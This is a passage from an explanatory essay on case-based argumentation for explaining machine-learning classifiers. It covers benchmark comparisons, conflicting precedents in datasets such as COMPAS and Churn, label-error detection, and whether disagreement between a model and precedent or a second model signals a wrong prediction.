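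| Dataset | Share of cases in the larger class | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA, conditional | AF-CBA, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 92.2% | 0.89 / 0.64 / 0.28 | 0.92 / 0.62 / 0.27 | 0.92 / 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.73 / 0.51 |
| Telephone customers | 73.4% | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.54 / 0.27 |
| Terrorist incidents | 94.8% | 0.98 / 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.38 | 0.95 / 0.56 / 0.20 |
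| COMPAS | 65.6% | 0.64 / 0.59 / 0.18 | 0.66 / 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.48 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.42 / 0.07 |

AF-CBA's accuracy is misleadingly close to that of the other methods. A program that always predicted the more common outcome would be right about 95 per cent of the time on the terrorist incidents and 66 per cent on COMPAS, almost exactly as often as AF-CBA. By the other two measures, AF-CBA was much worse than the decision tree at identifying suicide attacks. On the telephone customers, the conditional version beat the decision tree but not the random forest.

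AF-CBA did best on admissions, but that result is not robust. On a separate test set, the decision tree scored an MCC of 0.59 and the random forest 0.55, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 for the two versions of AF-CBA. Only 39 of the 500 applicants belonged to the smaller class, so the test set contained about eight of them.

The next table shows how often precedent settled the matter. Peters and colleagues report the first two shares, and the third is what remains.

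| Dataset | Preferences | One outcome justified | Both justified | Neither justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Conditional | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Admissions | Global | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Telephone customers | Conditional | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Telephone customers | Global | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| Terrorist incidents | Conditional | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Terrorist incidents | Global | 75% | 25% | 0% |
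| COMPAS | Conditional | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| COMPAS | Global | 3% | 97% | 0% |

On COMPAS with global preferences, the default decided 97 per cent of cases, so the scores barely measure reasoning from precedent. Peters and colleagues suggest that a high share of cases in which both outcomes are justified may be a sign that AF-CBA will perform poorly on a dataset.

They also compared the methods on just the cases where precedent supported a single outcome. There, AF-CBA usually did better than the other methods in cross-validation, except on the terrorist incidents. On COMPAS with conditional preferences, for example, its MCC was 0.43, against 0.36 for the random forest and 0.25 for the decision tree. But these cases were often easier for every method. On the telephone customers with global preferences, leaving out the other cases raised AF-CBA's accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent and the random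 forest's from 79 to 94 per cent, so most of AF-CBA's gain came from the choice of cases.

Peters and colleagues argue that AF-CBA's modest performance may be worth accepting because its arguments are simpler than decision trees. The arguments were never more than three moves deep, while the deepest decision tree had 35 levels. Comparing the number of branches is less fair, because an AF-CBA argument covers one case and a decision tree covers all of them. Someone who wants to understand one decision has to follow only one path through the tree. The trees also used default settings, with no attempt to keep them small. A short rule list, such as Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS, would have been a more demanding comparison.

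AF-CBA does not fully satisfy Rudin's demand either. Both versions take their preferences from the SHAP scores of a separate opaque model, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a black box in the process. Experts could write the preferences themselves, but the experiments did not test that.

Peters and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches. AF-CBA would decide the cases where precedent supports only one outcome, and a more accurate opaque model would decide the rest, with AF-CBA justifying that model's decisions afterwards. With conditional preferences, precedent would settle 71 per cent of the telephone customer cases. The people affected would need to know which method decided their case, because AF-CBA's argument is the actual reason for the outcome only when AF-CBA made the decision. Otherwise it is a justification, and the opaque model may have reached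 its decision on a different basis.

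## What can disagreement reveal about the dataset?

The lender approved A but refused G, who was the stronger applicant. This conflict lies entirely in the past cases, so finding it doesn't require a model. It shows that something is wrong with the records or with how the explainer interprets them, but it doesn't identify the problem.

### Why two past cases conflict

According to Peters and colleagues, conflict can arise because people who label data make mistakes or disagree, decision makers such as judges interpret the rules differently, or the recorded features leave out details that influenced a decision. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma add that features may depend on each other in ways the method misses.

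| Possible cause | What might have happened | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or value | A clerk recorded G's approval as a refusal, or typed an income of 50 instead of 15 | Compare the record with the original application |
| Missing feature | G had a recent bankruptcy, which the dataset leaves out | Look for a reason in the full file |
| Wrong direction | The lender distrusts people with very little debt, because they have hardly any credit history | See whether low debt turns up in many other conflicts |
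| Different decision makers | Two loan officers applied different standards | Ask several officers to decide the same file |

The lender should be able to settle the first possibility by checking the original application. To distinguish the others, the lender could show G's case to several officers without the original decision, first with only the three recorded features and then with the full file. If they refuse G on the three features alone, the assumed directions are probably wrong. If they approve G at first but refuse after reading the full file, the dataset lacks a feature. If they remain split after reading everything, their standards differ. If they all approve G both times, the first officer probably made a mistake.

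If adding a feature to the dataset removes conflicts, that is only weak evidence that the feature influenced the decisions. Two cases conflict only when one is at least as strong as the other on every feature, so adding a feature can remove conflicts but never create them. Even an irrelevant feature, such as applicants' house numbers, would remove some. A fairer test would compare the new feature with a copy whose values are shuffled among the applicants. If the real feature removes many more conflicts than the shuffled copy, it probably influenced the decisions.

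Assigning features the wrong directions can cause many conflicts even in data with no errors. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested this on 99,988 artificial cases about a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A fixed rule determined every label. It required an in-patient's hospital to be near and an out-patient's to be far away, so distance had no single direction. Two statistical methods for setting directions disagreed about distance, and neither could be right. With one method, 71.1 per cent of the cases were consistent, meaning that no other case forced the opposite outcome for them. With the other, 48.5 per cent were. When they removed distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the cases using the rest of the rule, all of the remaining cases were consistent.

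Some labels record what people themselves did, so there is no decision maker to question. In Churn, the dataset of telephone customers, two people with the same contract may want different things, so Prakken and Ratsma expect many conflicts there. They expect fewer in university admissions, where decision makers tend to share values, and almost none in data on whether mushrooms are poisonous.

### How common are conflicts?

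Researchers measure inconsistency either as the share of cases that at least one other case contradicts or as the share they would have to remove to make the case base consistent. The two measures give very different numbers because one strange case can contradict hundreds of ordinary ones, so removing a few cases may resolve most conflicts. The first three rows below come from Prakken and Ratsma, and the rest from Peters and colleagues, who reported only the second measure.

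| Dataset | Cases | Contradicted by another case | Removed for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 1.2% | 0.32% |
| Admission | 500 | 20.2% | 3.20% |
| Churn (2022) | 7,032 | 51.6% | 11.35% |
| Churn (2023) | 7,032 | – | 8.43% |
| US Supreme Court decisions | 6,000 | – | 16.83% |
| Missed medical appointments | 6,000 | – | 14.90% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,000 | – | 21.13% |
| Online payment fraud | 6,000 | – | 0% |

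These rates also depend on the number of cases, so they do not rank the datasets by quality. Prakken and Ratsma found that other customers contradicted 51.6 per cent of customers in the full Churn dataset but only 15.8 per cent in a random sample of 500, because each customer in the sample had fewer others to conflict with.

The two removal figures for Churn are harder to explain, since they cover the same number of customers. Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases Using Authoritativeness*, reported a third, 9.20 per cent. None of the three papers explains the differences. Before removing anything, the two papers by Peters and colleagues both counted 496 conflicts for Admission, but their count for Churn fell from 38,012 to 19,484. A better way of choosing which customers to remove could not have changed that count, so the two papers must have prepared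 the Churn data differently, perhaps with other features or a different ordering of their values. The oldest figure may differ for the same reason, or Prakken and Ratsma may have removed more customers than necessary.

Another comparison suggests that data preparation matters more than it seems. Van Woerkom and colleagues found 59.2 per cent of Churn customers consistent, against Prakken and Ratsma's 48.4 per cent, and attributed the difference to deleting duplicate records. But their dataset had only 22 fewer customers. Deleting an exact copy of a record leaves every other customer's conflicts unchanged, so this could have changed the result by only a fraction of a percentage point.

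The choice of directions had an even larger effect. When van Woerkom and colleagues set them by logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the features together, instead of by each feature's separate correlation with the outcome, consistency on Churn rose from 59.2 to 95.6 per cent. They take this as a sign that regression is the better method, and it may be, but the number of customers whose outcome no other customer forced also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010. This can happen when two features that rise together, such as time with the company and total spending, receive opposite directions. Hardly any customer is then at least as strong as another on both, so few cases can be compared, and only comparable cases can conflict. A consistency rate therefore means little without the share of cases whose outcome precedent forces.

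Conflicts seem to mark cases that are hard to predict. On the Churn dataset, Prakken and Ratsma's best classifier, a logistic regression, had an F1 score of 0.891 on consistent customers and 0.722 on inconsistent ones. They suggest telling users when a case is inconsistent. But the gap probably overstates how useful that warning would be, because they sorted the customers using the true outcomes. A customer who left even though precedent forced the outcome of staying counts as inconsistent, and such customers are hard to predict almost by definition. The explainer can report that precedent forces both outcomes for a new customer, but it cannot identify one who is about to become an exception, because the outcome isn't known yet.

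### Testing COMPAS

The most detailed investigation of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica published data on more than 11,000 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Van Woerkom and colleagues examined several parts of these data and found that the conflicts had quite different sources.

| What they tested | Features compared | Consistent cases | Most likely explanation |
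|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people reoffended | Age, sex, charge, time in jail and custody, earlier offences | 8.1% | The theory does not suit this outcome |
| Raw risk scores | Age, age at first arrest, sex, earlier offences, partnership | 0% | The data lack some of the tool's inputs |
| Recommended supervision, using raw scores | Three risk scores | 84% | The tool converts raw scores on several scales |
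| Recommended supervision, using converted scores | Three risk scores | 100% | The tool follows its own rule |

In their first test, which did not involve the tool, Van Woerkom and colleagues treated the later behaviour of each of 5,873 people as the outcome of a case. A few exceptional people caused most of the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. By the a fortiori rule, nobody with a milder record should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend, which conflicted with the cases of 2,296 people who did not.

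Two conflicting records can both be correct. As van Woerkom and colleagues point out, one person's reoffending does not set a precedent that others will follow. To test this explanation, they reduced the data to age and number of earlier offences, which left 1,342 distinct cases, only 4.2 per cent of them consistent. They then replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a short rule, which predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The relabelled data were necessarily fully consistent, because the rule never treats a younger person or one with more offences as a lower risk. The comparison shows that the choice of features, and the direction in which each was assumed to affect risk, could not have caused the conflicts on their own. It does not show that human judges would be as consistent as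 the rule.

To analyse the tool itself, the researchers needed a version of the theory that handles scores. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) use past cases to set upper and lower limits on a new person's score. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence has a risk score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four has a score of 8. On every feature, a 25-year-old woman with two earlier offences is at least as risky as the first woman and no riskier than the man. Her score should be between 5 and 8, so a score of 4 would be inconsistent with the past cases.

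The developers of COMPAS say its risk scores come largely from regression models, which add up weighted features. In a doctoral thesis, van Woerkom (2025) proves that such a model's outputs are always consistent. If one person's value on every feature is at least as risky as another's, each term in that person's sum is at least as large, and so is the total. Converting the total into a probability does not change the order. The result of 0 per cent for the raw scores therefore rules out an additive model of this kind that uses only the recorded features with the assumed directions.

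That leaves three explanations. The directions could be wrong, though the result hardly improved when van Woerkom and colleagues set them in two other ways. The tool could use some feature in a more complicated way, as Rudin and colleagues have argued it does with age. But a curved effect of age would not produce conflicts as long as risk never rose with age. Van Woerkom and colleagues prefer the third explanation, that the data lack some of the tool's inputs. According to the developers, the score for general reoffending also uses drug problems and education, neither of which ProPublica obtained. If the 30-year-old woman in the example had a serious drug problem and the 25-year-old did not, the younger woman's score of 4 might be consistent.

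This is the most plausible of the three, but only the missing inputs could confirm it. The figure of 0 per cent also sounds worse than it is, because a person counts as inconsistent if even one of the other 11,670 scores is out of order with theirs. A few odd scores could therefore make everyone count as inconsistent. The thesis mentions that Rudin and colleagues found people with low scores despite many earlier offences, and suggests that these people may account for much of the inconsistency.

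### An error that turned out to be several scales

COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. The researchers had nearly all the inputs for this level, and the recommendations were much more consistent. A manual for the New York version of COMPAS describes how to calculate the level, and the thesis finds that the Broward County recommendations match that description.

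COMPAS converts each raw score into a decile from 1 to 10, which shows where the person ranks in a comparison group. With raw scores, 84 per cent of the recommendations were consistent (81 per cent in the thesis), but with deciles, all of them were. This should be impossible if everyone's score goes through the same conversion. Grouping scores hides small differences between people, so more people count as at least as risky as someone else, and more recommendations can conflict. The thesis proves that grouping the inputs in this way can never raise consistency.

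Two men in the data show what went wrong.

| | Failure to appear, raw (decile) | General reoffending, raw (decile) | Violent reoffending, raw (decile) | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 21 (3) | 0.14 (7) | −0.95 (9) | 3 |
| Second man | 19 (3) | 0.11 (8) | −1.21 (8) | 4 |

The second man has lower raw scores than the first on all three measures but a higher level of supervision. This conflict disappears when deciles replace raw scores, because his lower raw score for general reoffending corresponds to a higher decile.

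In 2024, van Woerkom and colleagues called this an error in ProPublica's dataset but also listed other possible causes. One was that COMPAS used different comparison groups, such as one for men and one for women. They thought this unlikely, partly because both people were men of fairly similar age.

By 2025, van Woerkom had concluded that different comparison groups were the cause after all. The thesis reconstructs these groups by treating each assessment as a point and drawing a line between any two whose conversions contradict each other. An algorithm then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Each colour represents a group of people whose scores could all have been converted on the same scale. The algorithm needed three colours each for general reoffending and failure to appear, and one for violent reoffending.

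The reconstructed scales explain the two men's decile scores. On one scale, the seventh decile for general reoffending runs from 0.01 to 0.19, so a raw score of 0.14 becomes a 7. On the other two, a raw score of 0.11 becomes an 8.

With enough colours, an algorithm can account for any set of contradictions, so the reconstruction needs other support, and three findings provide some. A few colours are enough for about 12,500 assessments. One of the reconstructed scales closely matches a table the developers had published. Some groups were also more than 99.5 per cent male, although the algorithm had no information about sex. The exact membership of the groups is less certain, because some people would fit more than one scale.

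The conflicts had therefore led the researchers to a real feature of the tool that the dataset did not record. This feature matters for other research because two people with the same decile may have had quite different raw scores. The thesis notes that many studies, including ProPublica's original analysis, compare deciles across these groups. But the researchers could not identify the cause from the conflicts alone. They first took the conflicts for an error in the data, and corrected this only after a separate reconstruction.

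### Weighting precedents by their support

An explainer that argues from past cases has to do something about conflicts even when nobody has found their cause. Prakken and Ratsma's removals are one option, but they throw away records. Peters and colleagues instead keep every case and give each one a score for how well the others support it, which they call its authoritativeness. The simplest version is:

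α(c) = nₐ(c) ÷ (nₐ(c) + n_d(c))

Here c is a past case, and nₐ(c) is the number of cases, including c, that are at least as strong as c for its outcome and received that outcome. The number that are at least as strong but received the opposite outcome is n_d(c). If three cases, including c, agree and one disagrees, α(c) is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

Suppose the lender has eight more approved applicants, all stronger than A but weaker than G. Nine approvals, including A's own, support A and only G's refusal opposes it, so A scores 0.9. For G, the method counts everyone whose case for refusal is at least as strong as G's. These are G and B, who were refused, and the nine approved applicants, so G scores 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18. An explainer that favors well-supported precedents would cite A but not G.

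But the score works like a vote, and it can go wrong when few cases are counted. With only A, B and G in the case base, A has one case for it and one against, and scores 0.5. G has two for it (itself and B) and one against, and scores 0.67. The strange refusal has more authority than the approval it contradicts, because B's ordinary refusal counts in its favour. Peters and colleagues recommend a version that also considers what share of the whole case base supports the precedent, but in this example that would favour G even more.

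In the experiments, the weighting removed almost all conflicts from the explanations. On COMPAS, the number of times that a citable precedent forced the opposite of a person's recorded outcome fell from 492,176 to 0. On Churn, it fell from 19,484 to 4 with the recommended version. It is not entirely clear how this happens, because the new definition, as printed, rules out a precedent only if another has fewer relevant differences and at least as much authority. A precedent that forces an outcome has no relevant differences, so the definition should never rule it out. The experiments must have used a stricter selection than the printed definition.

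Whatever the exact mechanism, the weighting did not correct any labels. The record of the 23-year-old who did not reoffend is still in the data and, in van Woerkom's analysis, still contradicts the records of 1,765 people. The drop to 0 concerns only which precedents the explainer may cite, so it is not evidence that the dataset has improved.

Peters and colleagues want to avoid explanations that depend on admitting that the case base is inconsistent, which they consider unsatisfactory for users. Prakken and Ratsma had argued that pointing out such conflicts may give users meaningful information, and their argument seems stronger for a lender's records. Suppose one branch had refused a small number of strong applicants because of where they lived. Each refusal would conflict with many ordinary approvals and receive a low score, so the explainer would rarely cite it. An auditor looking for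 discrimination would want to see those refusals. The weighting could still help if the explainer showed both counts. From "Nine similar or stronger applicants approved, one refused", a loan officer could see that past decisions mostly favored approval and that there is an exception to look into.

Another approach is to leave the conflict in place and work out what a decision maker can do without making it worse. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) builds on the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto's rule that a court must avoid creating new inconsistencies. Its example concerns people who worked abroad and want to change their country of residence for tax. In one precedent, a person had a permanent job abroad but had been there for only a month, and the court refused the change because the stay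 was short. In the other, a person with the same job and length of stay had also opened a foreign bank account, and the court allowed the change because of the job. The precedents conflict over whether a short stay outweighs a permanent job.

A third person has a permanent job and a short stay, and still owns a house at home. Refusing the change adds no new conflict, because under the first precedent a short stay already outweighs a job, and the house is a further reason to refuse. Allowing it would mean that the job outweighs the short stay and the house together, which no court has said and which would contradict the first precedent in a new way. The court therefore has to refuse, even though its precedents conflict. The explanation identifies the house as the deciding fact.

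This handles conflict without hiding any of the cases, but it needs the reasons for each decision, which training data usually lack. A lender could use it on A and G only if its officers had recorded why they approved one and refused the other.

### Searching for wrong labels directly

Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed confident learning, one of the best-known methods built to find mistakes in labels. It starts by splitting the data into parts and training a model on all but one of them. The model then predicts the labels in the part left out, and the process repeats until every case has such a prediction. Leaving cases out of training matters because a model may memorise the wrong labels it was trained on.

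The method next sets a threshold for each label, which is the average probability the model gives that label across the cases that have it. A case is suspect if the model's probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold. For example, if approved applicants have an average approval probability of 0.8 and refused applicants have an average refusal probability of 0.7, those averages are the thresholds. G, which is labeled as refused, is suspect if the model gives it a 0.95 probability of approval. A is not suspect if the model gives it a 0.25 probability of refusal.

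Confident learning has some advantages over looking for conflicts between precedents. It picks out G, whereas the conflict alone implicates A and G equally. It does not require knowing which outcome each feature favours, so it also works on images and text, and it can handle more than two labels.

This method's weakness is that it relies on a model's predictions. If a lender's staff had wrongly refused nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, a model trained on those decisions would learn to predict refusals there, and the method might then flag the few correct approvals as errors. A comparison of precedents could still find a refused applicant who was stronger on every feature than an approved one, which would give the lender a specific pair of files to read. The comparison is also a more independent check on a model, since a label flagged by the same kind of model may reflect that model's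 mistake.

Neither method can distinguish a wrong label from a missing feature. If the lender refused G because of a bankruptcy that isn't in the dataset, G would still conflict with A, and confident learning would still flag it. Changing G's label to approval would then remove the conflict but make a correct label wrong.

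## Does disagreement show that the prediction is wrong?

When two past cases conflict, the lender can compare the files. A new applicant has no outcome yet, so when precedent and the model disagree about her, the lender can only estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. The estimate depends on how often precedent fails to support wrong predictions and how often it fails to support correct ones.

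### Support for correct and wrong predictions

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma measured both. They used five-fold cross-validation to collect predictions from the best of six classifiers for each dataset. The best classifier was a random forest for the graduate admissions data and a logistic regression for the Churn data on telephone customers. They then counted how often precedent forced the outcome that the classifier had predicted.

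| Dataset | Correct predictions with support | Wrong predictions with support | How many times as common lack of support was among wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 95.09% | 68.75% | 6.4 |
| Churn, all customers | 96.88% | 93.51% | 2.1 |
| Churn, 500 customers | 75.55% | 59.34% | 1.7 |

The last column is the ratio of the other two. On Admission, 31.25 per cent of wrong predictions lacked support, about 6.4 times the rate for correct ones (4.91 per cent).

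On Churn, the larger case base gave a slightly better ratio but exposed far fewer mistakes. About 41 per cent of the wrong predictions lacked support with 500 customers, but only about 6 per cent did with the full dataset. Prakken and Ratsma attribute the drop to the dataset's size and inconsistency. Since extra cases never remove a forced outcome, a large, inconsistent case base supports almost any prediction, including the wrong ones.

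### How likely is an unsupported prediction to be wrong?

Bayes' rule combines these ratios with the model's overall error rate:

odds of error after seeing no support = odds of error before × the ratio in the last column

Suppose the admissions model is wrong about 5 per cent of applicants. The odds of error are 1 to 19, and multiplying by 6.4 gives 6.4 to 19, or a probability of about 25 per cent. If the Churn model is wrong about 20 per cent of customers, the odds go from 1 to 4 to about 2.1 to 4, or 34 per cent. For every 1,000 predictions, that means:

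| | Admission, 5% wrong | Full Churn, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 16 | 13 |
| Correct but unsupported | 47 | 25 |
| Share of unsupported predictions that are wrong | 25% | 34% |
| Share of supported predictions that are wrong | 3.7% | 19.4% |

The two error rates are only illustrations, but they show why most unsupported predictions can be correct even when lack of support is a real warning sign. The admissions model makes 19 correct predictions for every wrong one, so a small fraction of the correct ones still outnumbers a large fraction of the wrong ones. With a ratio of 6.4, an unsupported prediction is more likely to be wrong than right only if the model errs on more than about 14 per cent of cases. With the ratio for the full Churn data, that threshold is about a third.

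Support is not very reassuring either. On Churn, it lowers the chance of error only from 20 per cent to 19.4 per cent.

The Admission result also rests on very few mistakes. If the classifier made one prediction for each of the 500 applicants, the published percentages fit 32 wrong predictions, 10 of them unsupported, and 468 correct ones, 23 of them unsupported. On those counts, 10 of the 33 unsupported predictions, or 30 per cent, were wrong. With only 32 mistakes, the true share of mistakes that lack support could plausibly be between about 18 and 49 per cent.

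The test also does not separate applicants like C, whose refusal contradicts precedent, from those like D, for whom precedent forces neither outcome. C's case should be the stronger warning, but Prakken and Ratsma do not report how much stronger. Until someone measures that, a lender has good reason to review unsupported predictions but not to reverse them automatically.

### Why precedent misses so many mistakes

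Precedent would catch far more mistakes if the classifiers made them at random. Prakken and Ratsma also considered reversing every recorded outcome, which makes every case a mistake. Precedent would support 20.2 per cent of these artificial mistakes on Admission and 51.6 per cent on the full Churn data, compared with 68.75 and 93.51 per cent of the classifiers' real mistakes.

The likely reason is that real mistakes tend to involve unusual people, such as a customer who is about to leave although her record looks like those of loyal customers. The classifier and the explainer both rely on those loyal customers' records, so both support the prediction that she will stay. Wrong labels and missing features can also mislead both methods.

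Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. They study pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true, but their formula works for any two classifiers with two possible outcomes:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 5 per cent of cases and a checker on 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent of cases, so the checker disagrees with nine out of ten of the model's mistakes. With the same error rates but a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5 per cent, and the checker disagrees with only half of the mistakes. At worst, the checker repeats all of the model's mistakes and disagrees with none of them, although it is still wrong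 on only 10 per cent of cases.

A second model trained on the same data often has this problem. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) trained neural networks to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, using the same data as an earlier model. With ordinary training, the new networks corrected 28 to 40 per cent of the earlier model's mistakes. On income data, the figure was 14 to 22 per cent.

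In one version, the researchers made the second model disagree more by giving extra weight in training to the cases that the first model got wrong. With the heaviest weighting on the income data, the second model corrected 70 per cent of the first model's mistakes, but mainly because it disagreed so often, on 56 per cent of all cases. Its own accuracy fell from 77 to 56 per cent.

If two lenders train their systems on the same data, a refusal from the second can also be weak evidence that the first was right. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that when decision makers share training data, their systems more reliably fail the same individuals.

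Large language models also tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, random guessing would have made them agree a third of the time, but one pair of closely related models agreed 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models generally had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

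Choosing a checker that differs more from the model it checks gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models and read their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. That share rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts from internal activity in another way. When they used the models' written answers, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

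Agreement and disagreement are therefore not equally informative. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares language models on programming tasks, calls agreement weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data, and disagreement strong evidence that something needs checking. The researchers first found an error they had missed in an accepted code translation when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, produced a different result. They add that two different outputs can both be acceptable in programming. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, one must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

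### Checking a prediction against nearby cases

The a fortiori rule compares cases one feature at a time. The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, uses distance instead. It first removes unusual cases from the training data, then calculates:

trust score = distance to the nearest case with another outcome ÷ distance to the nearest case with the predicted outcome

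A score below 1 means that the nearest past case had a different outcome from the one predicted. If the case base contains only loan applicants A, who was approved, and B, who was refused, we can measure the distance between applicants by adding up their differences in income, debt and years employed. C is 8 away from A and 32 away from B. The model refused C, so the trust score is 8 ÷ 32, or 0.25, which is a clear warning. D is 20 away from B and 8 away from A. The model approved D, so the score is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5.

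The two methods agree about C but not about D. Precedent does not support D's approval, but the trust score treats D as close enough to A. The trust score gives fewer warnings of this kind, but it also ignores whether a difference makes the applicant better or worse, so an applicant with 8,000 less debt than A is as far from A as one with 8,000 more.

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five standard datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. It identified both correct and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence, a number most classifiers produce with each prediction. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images, the score helped little or not at all, and the researchers describe their result on one 100-class image dataset as essentially negative.

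A proof shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a low trust score means that the model probably disagrees with the best possible classifier, which always predicts the most likely outcome for the recorded features. This guarantee does not cover every mistake, because even that classifier can be wrong. If 70 per cent of customers with a certain record stay, it predicts that all of them will stay and is wrong about the other 30 per cent. Neither the trust score nor precedent can pick out those customers from the same features.

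It is important to compare disagreement with the model's own confidence, which is available without extra computation. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), none of the more advanced methods consistently beat a standard confidence score at finding wrong predictions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found that a simple confidence score performed best overall in a wider comparison of image classifiers. Prakken and Ratsma did not test whether lack of support adds information beyond the classifier's confidence. If most unsupported predictions also have low confidence, a lender could find most of them without a case base.

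A method could also combine the two signals. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) uses both the neighbouring cases and the classifier's output to judge how far to trust each prediction. In its example on credit card defaults, the method generally lowered the score of predictions that were wrong. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) proposes using past cases to help bank analysts judge which of a model's alerts to trust.

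### Choosing between a network and past cases

Some systems have to settle the disagreement themselves. *Justifying Convolutional Neural Network with Argumentation for Explainability* (Oo, Nguyen and Theeramunkong, 2022) pairs a neural network with a program that finds similar past sentences. Both classify the sentiment of customer reviews in the Myanmar language. The researchers used 61 per cent of their 25,104 labelled sentences to train the network, a separate 18 per cent as the case base, and the rest for testing. Keeping the first two sets apart should reduce shared errors, since a wrong label in one set does not appear in the other, but it cannot correct mistakes that the labellers made in both sets.

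If the two methods agree, the system gives their answer and shows the most similar sentence as the reason. If they differ, one version uses fixed rules that take account of how strongly each method favours its answer. A second version adds exceptions based on the network's other likely answers and the second and third most similar sentences.

| Method | Accuracy | Network outputs justified |
|---|---|---|
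| Neural network alone | 87.59% | – |
| Similar sentences alone | 71.57% | – |
| Combined, fixed rules | 88.32% | 69.95% |
| Combined, with exceptions | 88.28% | 74.53% |

The combination was less than one percentage point more accurate than the network, and the accuracy figures help explain why. Even if the similar sentences gave the right answer every time the network was wrong, the network would still be right in about 70 per cent of the cases where only one of the two was right. A system that always followed the similar sentences would therefore lose accuracy, as Rudin feared users would if they followed a weaker explainer. The small gain suggests that the rules identified some of the exceptions.

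A less accurate checker can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one language model answer a question and measure how unlikely that answer is according to a second model. In their example, the first model confidently gives the wrong year, 1942, for the United States' entry into the Second World War, and the second assigns that answer a low probability. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to write its own answer.

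Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a broad multiple-choice test, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the ability gap between the two models made no clear difference on this test. On some factual questions where the models also had a text to consult, however, the first model's uncertainty was the better guide. For one pair of models, it scored 0.80, against 0.69 for the second model's surprise.

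### Do people decide better when they see a disagreement?

A warning that is right a quarter of the time is useful only if people can tell when it is right. Ratsma (2020), in *Unboxing the Black Box using Case-Based Argumentation*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, considered using precedents to monitor an opaque model as well as to justify or replace it. A user experiment gave tentative evidence that monitoring was a suitable role. But experiments with other kinds of second opinion suggest that people often respond to a disagreement without working out which opinion is right.

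Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the predictions of a model that classified 15 of the reviews correctly, and some also saw another person's judgement. People who saw this second opinion were less likely to follow the model, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. In a second experiment with 516 people, the pattern was much the same whether participants thought the second opinion came from a person or another AI, and accuracy fell in two of the four groups that received one.

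The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. The reviewers who disagreed most often with the model agreed with it only 30 per cent of the time. Since the model was right on 75 per cent of the reviews, those reviewers could have been right on at most 55 per cent. In a third experiment, 336 people could decide when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model. This result is promising, but people who choose to ask may be more careful in other ways.

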